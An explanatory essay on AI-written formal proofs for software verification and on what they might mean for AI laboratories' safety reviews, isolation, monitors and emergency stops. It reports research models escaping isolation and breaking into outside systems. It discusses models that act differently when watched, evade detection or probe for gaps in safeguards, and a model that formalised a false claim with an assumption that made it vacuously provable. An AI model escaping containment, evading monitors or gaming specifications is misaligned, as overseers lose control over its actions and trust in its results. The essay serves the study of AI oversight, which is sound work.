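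Writing so much text is expensive because AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Lim and colleagues list this cost among the things the approach still has to reduce. Other groups have started working on reducing it. *RAIN* (2026) presents an agent designed for Rocq proofs that costs significantly less than general coding agents on theorems that both can prove. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) divides Lean proofs among several specialised agents and reports savings of up to 30.9% over the strongest competing system.

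### What the theorems leave out

A fuzz harness usually calls a library in one fixed way, and the proof covers only that way. Lim and colleagues give the example of a small library that opens a data stream, reads from it and closes it. The harness reads only once, so the proof succeeds even though the library has a bug that appears on the second read.

Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and a program reads 40, then tries to read another 40. Only 24 are left, so the library should return 24. But it compares the request with the stream's total size of 64 bytes, so it copies all 40, including 16 from memory beyond the end of the stream. Reading in pieces is a normal way to use such a library, so a customer who saw the label "verified" could reasonably expect this to work.

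Lim and colleagues, who have long worked on fuzzing, propose a different kind of harness. Its input bytes determine which functions it calls, in what order and with what values, and it skips any call that the library's rules forbid. A proof with this harness would cover every program that uses the library correctly, much as TTTech Auto's proofs covered any permitted input from the rest of the car. Such proofs are harder because the sequence of calls can be any length and the library keeps state between calls, so Lim and colleagues have published harnesses of this kind for 29 libraries as a challenge to others.

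A library can also return a wrong answer without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such errors as logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work, and notes that they rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. Some harnesses test for them, for example by compressing data, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original. For libraries with such harnesses, the theorem includes the harness's check. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format.

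The models of the processor and operating system also cover only single-threaded programs with no parts loaded at run time, and they assume the hardware works correctly. Other projects suggest that some of these limits are temporary.

| Project | What the proof covers | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Zellic and V12 | A complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most PCs | Experts guided the models |
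| Google DeepMind | Security properties of Signal's messaging code, on 64-bit ARM processors | People guided the writing of the specifications |
| xv6 | A small operating-system kernel on RISC-V, including concurrency | People set the goal, and many Claude agents worked in parallel |

Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe in *AlphaProof Code* the Signal project, which left the original code unmodified. The xv6 work in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) is the closest of the three to seL4 and to the software on a control unit.

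### From guided steps to complete proofs

In 2025 a model still needed an expert's guidance. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, describes an engineer's attempt to translate one of their own old research papers into Lean. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote nearly all of the 2,535 lines under the engineer's direction. About halfway through the plan, the engineer judged that the work had gone more slowly than it would have by hand.

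Most of the agent's errors were easy to correct, but rare misunderstandings that Lean did not reject took more work to fix. The agent wrote these misunderstandings into the comments, then later read the comments and treated them as correct.

By July 2026 the results were much stronger. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave Claude Code the statements of 4,257 theorems from Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. Proving just one can take an expert hours or days. The agent proved all of them without expert help, and all 217 theorems about parts of Rust's standard library. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their tests, which were mostly easier.

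Human experts had already chosen and proved those statements, and Iris is public, so the model may have seen some of the proofs in training. The agent also proved another 72 theorems that nobody had yet ported from Rocq to Lean, so possible exposure in training matters less for them.

In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested Claude Code on writing both specifications and proofs for small programming problems described in ordinary language. It wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems. Given a correct specification, it produced a proven program for 87.5% of them. The researchers had to restrict some scores to the correct part of the benchmark, so even specifications that specialists had prepared for a test contained errors.

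### Why the proof needs no trust in its author

Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one only requires a program that applies fixed rules to each step. For the loop that adds eight torque losses of up to 50 each, a model might invent the claim that the total after i rounds is at most 40 × i. The checker rejects this claim because a single round can add 50. If the model proposes 50 × i instead, the checker accepts it, whether the model understood the problem or guessed. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that an invented proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the agent has to try again.

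The checking program still has to be right. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug that made Lean display a bogus proof as correct. Lean's developers have fixed the bug. Users can run the same proof through several independently written checkers, which Lean (2026) lists on its website, so that they are less likely to accept a false proof because of a bug in one program.

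Someone must also check that the model has proved the intended statement. Kan and colleagues' software rejected any attempt that removed or altered a theorem, or that used a command for leaving a proof unfinished. These checks are simple because the statement existed before the agent started.

When an AI model writes both the statement and its proof, a correct proof may be worthless. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, give an example in which a model had to formalise the deliberately wrong claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model added the assumption that x is a natural number. Since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition is never true and the false claim becomes provable. Selvaraj warned of the same problem in models of driverless cars.

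Tolmach and Klaus also cite research on how common such mistakes are. One agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. The software accepted 89.5% of the translations, but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original. In another test, models' formal descriptions of existing software scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code. Using a second model to check the work is only a partial safeguard, since AI reviewers in a further study missed a quarter of the failures.

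People therefore still have to read the specification, which is far shorter than the proof. In the Signal project, Chaudhuri and colleagues count about 6.5 million lines of proof, plus 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that a reader has to trust. Those 26,000 lines are about 1/250 the length of the proof, but still three times the length of seL4's C code.

### Which obstacles remain for cars and robots

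Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial on production car or robot code, so the evidence comes from software that resembles it in some respects.

| Obstacle | Effect so far | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation | Removed in the software tried | State the main property |
| Proof maintenance | Reduced | Decide whether the property should change |
| Missing specifications | Reduced | Review drafts |
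| Wrong specifications | Untouched | Find out what the product should do |
| Floating-point and timing behaviour | Untouched | Build suitable models, and measure |
| Tool qualification | Untouched | Convince an assessor |
| Legacy code | Reduced | Model the processor and surroundings |

Scania's researchers spent 1 to 1.5 person-months annotating one steering module, while the developers of the libraries in the Anthropic project wrote no annotations. Claude also had to find facts that hold on every pass through a loop, which Scania's AutoDeduct prototype could not do. For companies that prefer to keep contracts in their C code, *SpecAgent* (2026) generates them in Frama-C's specification language and repairs them when verification fails. As with AutoDeduct, someone still has to review the contract for the main function.

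Maintaining proofs now takes less human work because a model can write a new proof when the code changes. In the xv6 project, a program constantly rechecks all 1.6 million lines of proof while the agents edit them. Theorem reports moving 1,276 textbook statements from Rocq to Lean with about two person-days of human work, and estimates that doing it by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years. Unlike a textbook, Scania's software changes every week, and no published project has kept AI-written proofs up to date through years of product releases. Each new proof also uses tokens, even when the code change is small.

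A missing specification is less of an obstacle when a company already has something that can serve as one. Fuzz tests served as the specification for the libraries, and a published standard did for zlib. BMW's table of fallback modes could do the same. An AI model can also draft a specification from ordinary sentences, and may well take less than the two to three minutes per requirement that Bosch's method took.

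A proof cannot establish whether the requirements themselves are right. Scania's requirements did not determine what the backup steering should do at 1.5 km/h, so an AI model could have proved that software leaving the backup steering off at that speed met the requirements. A good model might flag the gap, but an engineer who knows the truck would have to resolve it. Making proofs easier to produce may even worsen the problem if managers take "verified" to mean "correct" and cut the reviews that catch such errors.

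These projects offer no clear evidence about the kind of floating-point control code that stopped Scania's second module. The crash theorem shows that a program ends, but not how soon. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library that AI wrote entirely in assembly language, comes with proofs that its code runs in constant time on six processor families, including the older ARM processors common in embedded devices. "Constant time" means that the duration does not depend on secret data, so an attacker cannot learn a key by timing the program. A routine that always took a full second would qualify, but it would be too slow for a brake controller. Proving a limit in milliseconds requires a model of the processor's caches, and a robot's stopping distance also depends on its brakes.

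Tool qualification could become easier, because under ISO 26262 a company would not need to qualify the AI model if a qualified checker examined everything the AI wrote. Running two independent checkers might lower the required confidence level further, as comparing the output of two code generators does. But the processor model and the software that generates the theorem could also contain undetected errors, so an assessor would want evidence about both. There is no public example of a car-industry assessor accepting an AI-written proof in place of tests.

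Legacy code has become easier to verify because these methods work on compiled programs, so nobody has to rewrite the code in a language like SPARK. In *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026), an agent instead prepared parts of two widely used C projects, curl and libuv, for existing verification tools, which then exposed past faults in the projects. At Ford and TTTech Auto, researchers had to do similar preparation themselves or write scripts for it.

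Car software would still need different theorems, because a brake controller must keep running until the driver switches the car off, whereas a decompression program should end. The controller also handles interrupts, shares data with other tasks and contains calibration parameters that change its behaviour. Each processor family in a company's ECUs would need its own mathematical model, although companies could share these models.

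The quickest benefit might come from combining AI with the analysers that some car companies already use. Reviewing Astrée's alarms in the truck brake controller by hand would take an engineer more than three weeks. Without anyone writing a new specification, an AI agent could try to prove each alarm false or produce an input that triggers the error, and engineers would review only the unresolved cases.

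## What the record predicts for AI laboratories

The companies that build the most capable AI models can now produce proofs easily, as Anthropic's work on 123 libraries showed. But they still rely on tests, monitoring and written arguments to decide whether a new model is safe enough to use or release. The record in cars and robots gives some guidance on where they might adopt proof in those decisions.

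### How laboratories judge a new model

A capability threshold is a level of ability, for example at breaking into computers, beyond which a laboratory requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company requires safeguards even during development. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra became the first model to reach Critical, in September 2026. With the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

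Thresholds resemble ASILs in that greater danger requires more work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) compares the safety levels that Anthropic introduced in 2023 with those of ISO 26262. But a laboratory has to measure what a model can do, whereas a car engineer can rate a hazard by considering what a function does. A test may miss an ability that a more skilled user would bring out, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single measurement as a lower limit. OpenAI has also counted a threshold as crossed when it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. The decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so two careful teams could reach different answers from the same test results. Under ISO 26262, anyone who enters the same three classes in the grid gets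 the same ASIL.

The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI describes most of its criteria for loss of control as exploratory. When it accepts a remaining risk, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

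OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. The table follows the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
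| External deployment | People and organisations use it widely | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research. A safety review must approve both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

The company tightened these rules after an incident in July 2026, when research models got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models moved "beyond the intended boundaries despite existing controls". In September, another research model gained limited internet access. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and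 OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours after that.

OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, the structured arguments that developers of driverless cars already use. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

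Other laboratories have policies of the same general kind. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one by 2025, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The staged reviews and plans for safety cases are OpenAI's, and other laboratories may work differently.

### Laws, pledges and auditors

Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that laboratories still "largely set their own rules". Governments have begun to change this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The news site TensorFeed reports that the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and that its heaviest duties fall on companies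 with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for a similar framework and gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both. The framework relies on evaluations, expert advice and judgement, so a laboratory can apparently meet these duties without formally proving anything. Carmakers can also comply with ISO 26262 without formal proofs, although that standard at least rates formal verification.

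Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on in December.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Its own staff team for safety monitoring, an outside auditor under contract, and a published timetable for technical controls |
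| End of January 2027 | Basic company standards for those controls and, as an aim, a compliance review by independent board members |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord also leaves most of the specification work to the companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the controls should ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". No tool can check for "unexpected" access until somebody lists the access a model is allowed to have.

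The value of an audit depends on what the auditor may see and whether the company can ignore the result. ZVEI noted that no qualification scheme exists for assessors of car software, and AI auditing is even newer. Lehane supports a California bill that would set rules on the registration and independence of AI auditors. OpenAI has let four outside organisations work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them and sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

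### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that tests alone can never justify enough confidence in a very capable model. Testers may overlook a dangerous input that an attacker later finds, and a model might behave well only when it detects a test. The paper proposes "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. One of its examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA.

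| Part | Purpose | In the DNA example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what the system's outputs will cause | Relates a molecule's structure to its ability to cause disease |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | Rejects sequences that could help to produce a pathogen or poison |
| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification in the world model | Checks that a sequence's risk stays below a cautious limit |

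The guarantee may be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it fails. Dalrymple and colleagues rate each part on a scale of how much safety it would provide. For the verifier, the scale runs from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong. Ordinary testing rates 1 or 2, and automated attacks on the system rate 4 or 5. Level 8 requires a known limit on how much the tests have left uncovered.

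The last case on the scale for world models requires no world model, because the property holds in every possible world. A rule that a program never sends data to an address outside a fixed list comes close, since verifying it requires a description of the processor but not of people or the economy. Verifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a model of everyone who might follow the advice.

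Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee over time. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that the verifier has proved the system safe for n steps. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Over a thousand steps, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 99.9% if the risk per step, ε, is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. One remedy in the paper is to approve a system for a limited period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

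### Objections and replies

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI system can carry out a complicated dangerous plan only if somebody or something can predict the world well enough for the plan to work. This last reply is weaker than it seems, because the predictions might come from a neural network that nobody can interpret, and the paper's stronger levels call for a world model that experts can audit.

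Harm is also very hard to specify. A measurable substitute may track harm in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do. This shows that other approaches share the problem, but it does not solve it. They also answer that AI can help by suggesting specifications or finding cases where two of them differ. This has some support, since AI models already draft specifications for small programs, but Scania's steering requirements show that a draft cannot settle what a system should do when nobody has decided.

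Other critics argue from mathematics. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no universal procedure can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems without error, in every case and in a practical time. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) measures complexity as the length of the shortest program that can produce a given piece of data. It shows that no finite verifier, even with unlimited computing power, can prove compliance in all the compliant cases of arbitrarily high complexity. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem about gatekeepers for AI agents.

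These theorems allow for a verifier that fails to approve some safe systems. Astrée, for example, raises false alarms about correct code, yet Bosch's developers use it daily. A laboratory could likewise refuse any program that its verifier cannot prove safe. This would cause little trouble for a small access-control program, since engineers can rewrite it until the proof succeeds. Nobody knows how to rewrite a large trained model in that way, so the laboratory might have to refuse every version of it.

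*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) made a similar distinction. It concluded that current methods could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced models behave, but it named AI-written code and containment measures as possible subjects for formal verification. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect partial successes, such as verified sensors, remote shutdown switches and hardware that works only in permitted places, even if their most ambitious proposals fail.

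ARIA, a British government research agency where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, set out to test the larger idea in a programme called Safeguarded AI. The agency originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with the kind of quantitative guarantees people expect in nuclear power and passenger aviation. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) reported that it had broken off the selection for the programme's machine-learning part and would extend its work on tools to software and hardware verification.

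ARIA revised the programme's plan in May 2026. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes open-source tools that large groups of AI agents could use to produce formally verified products, and its *Safeguarded AI* page names cybersecurity as the main application. The programme has moved towards targets like those where proof has lasted in other industries. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI, so the revision is not evidence that the original plan had failed.

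### Four predictions

Laboratories could apply rigorous methods to the software that isolates a model, the monitors that check its actions, the safety argument about it, or its behaviour. These targets differ in how well they meet the conditions that helped techniques survive in cars and robots.

| Condition | Isolation and access control | Monitors on agents' actions | Safety arguments | Proofs about behaviour |
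|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little specification work | Mostly | Only for fixed rules | Yes | No |
| Fit with existing tools | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Credit under a standard or law | None for proof | Some | Some | None |
| Small, stable component | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Owner who can require the result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The predictions below describe OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the end of 2028. The percentages are judgements, because the record contains too few cases to calculate them from.

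| Target | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation and access control | Proof is in niche use: at least one laboratory maintains proofs through successive versions of this software | 75% | The laboratories or their auditors describe the software in detail, and none reports a maintained proof |
| Monitors on agents' actions | Monitoring is routine, and tests remain the main evidence that it works | 85% | Two of the three stop monitoring most agents, or a proof replaces the tests of a monitor that itself uses AI |
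| Safety arguments | Routine use: at least two laboratories write a structured argument for every major model | 80% | Two of the three release major models during 2028 without one |
| Proofs about behaviour | Pilot only for general-purpose models | 90% | A laboratory releases such a model mainly because of a proof about how it behaves |

**Isolation and access control** software decides which files, tools and networks a model can reach. To prove that an agent contacts only permitted addresses, engineers show that the rule holds at the start and that no single operation can break it. As in Selvaraj's proof about a driverless car's planner, the agent may request anything, so the result does not depend on its intentions. *Containment Verification* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents.

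*Containment Verification* proves a property of a mathematical description of the software. The description leaves out timing, hardware and tasks that run at the same time, and the proof does not extend to the Python program that actually runs. The paper therefore also recommends conventional isolation and human review of the small part that connects the two. It warns that a verifier can accept a safety rule that never applies to anything, as happened with Bosch's requirement on energy recovery. In OpenAI's July incident, the models reached the internet through an internal service that had an ordinary purpose. A correct proof would not have stopped them if its description had left out that service.

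An emergency stop is another good candidate for proof, and a training job is easier to stop safely than a humanoid robot. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Output also halts if the system itself fails, much as a robot stops when a wire in its safety circuit breaks. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay arises because the system stores permissions briefly before rechecking them. If each server checks at least every 30 seconds and stops within 5 seconds of a refusal, output must end within 35 seconds, and engineers could prove that the code keeps to both limits.

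A proof about the halt would not have helped much in September, when the stop came two and a half hours after people began investigating. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet. Detection may now cause the longest delay, and it is harder to specify than the halt.

Confidence in the prediction is limited because no law or standard gives credit for such proofs and laboratories keep rebuilding their research systems. They may also keep a successful proof secret, which would make niche use hard to recognise.

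**Monitors on agents' actions.** OpenAI already monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external uses. Some monitoring rules are exact, such as a ban on deleting certain records, and engineers could prove that a monitor enforces them. But a monitor must also judge whether an agent has gone beyond what its user wanted. That judgment usually takes another AI model, and nobody has a precise specification for it, just as nobody has one for recognizing a pedestrian.

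OpenAI therefore tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of situations where a model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company rated everything the system missed as low severity. Such a small test leaves much uncertainty, since even a monitor that caught all of 30 serious cases could have a true miss rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence. The cases also came from misbehaviour that somebody had already noticed, so the test gives little evidence of how well the system catches kinds that everyone had missed.

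False alarms set a practical limit on monitoring at AI laboratories too. If agents take ten million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, it raises 1,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would occupy about 21 people full time. Laboratories can give most of this work to AI, but they then have to test the AI reviewer as well.

A safety argument about a model is easy to start because it can combine whatever evidence a laboratory already has. OpenAI's written justification for accepting a risk is a step towards such an argument, and the new laws and audits give every large developer a reason to produce similar documents.

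Routine use would not guarantee good arguments. A laboratory writes its own argument and, under the accord, hires its own auditor. No standard yet defines how much evidence is enough. An argument becomes a formality if nobody can use it to delay a release. A better sign of the argument's value would be a case where an assessor found a weak claim and the laboratory changed its plans.

**Proofs about a model's behaviour.** Of the four targets, this one meets the fewest conditions. Nobody can state precisely what a general-purpose model must never say or do across all its uses, and the networks that current verifiers handle are far smaller than a leading model. Each new model would also need a new proof. Researchers will probably prove narrow facts about small networks or parts of larger ones, which could be useful in a safety argument. The estimate should rise if researchers find a way to turn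 a trained model into ordinary code that a verifier can analyse, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss. It should also rise if they develop a useful specification of harm that holds up when a capable system searches for ways around it.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Unlike a brake, an AI model might behave better when it is being watched, so test results could make it look safer than it is. OpenAI's framework includes a tier for models that can reliably evade several methods of detection. This possibility makes tests less reliable for laboratories than for carmakers. It also makes proof more attractive, since a proof about access control covers every request, including those a model makes to get around the controls.

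The same difference makes a proof's assumptions more fragile, because a capable model, unlike rain, may search for the one case that an engineer forgot. It also makes probability calculations less reliable. Mobileye's argument for two sensing systems needed their failures to be independent, but a model that deliberately looks for a way past two safeguards doesn't need both to fail by chance at the same time. OpenAI's layers of protection are sensible, but simply multiplying their failure rates would not give a reliable estimate of how often all of them will fail together.

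Laboratories also change their systems faster than carmakers do, and their rules are less settled. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because they had become outdated. Scania struggled with far smaller changes every week. Such rapid change most weakens the case for proofs about a model, which lose their value when the next model arrives. A proof about isolation can survive a change of model because it doesn't depend on the model.

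Two differences favour AI laboratories. The laboratories own and operate much of their software, as CERN does, while many carmakers buy finished control units from suppliers. The need to hire specialists was an obstacle to proof at Scania, but laboratories can try it without hiring them first, because their own models can make the first attempt and their engineers can review the specification.

The cost of mistakes found late, which gave chip designers a reason to use proof, may matter as much. Mistakes can still be expensive for a laboratory, even though it can correct its code within hours. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Pauses that long keep very expensive computers from their most important work, so a laboratory that expects more pauses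 has a financial reason to verify its isolation software early.

Using an AI model to write proofs makes them easier to produce, but it creates a risk that carmakers did not face in their trials, because that model may be the one the software has to confine, or a closely related model. A proof checker would not detect a gap in the rule being proved, so people, or tools that do not depend on the same model, have to write or review both the rule and the description of the system it applies to.
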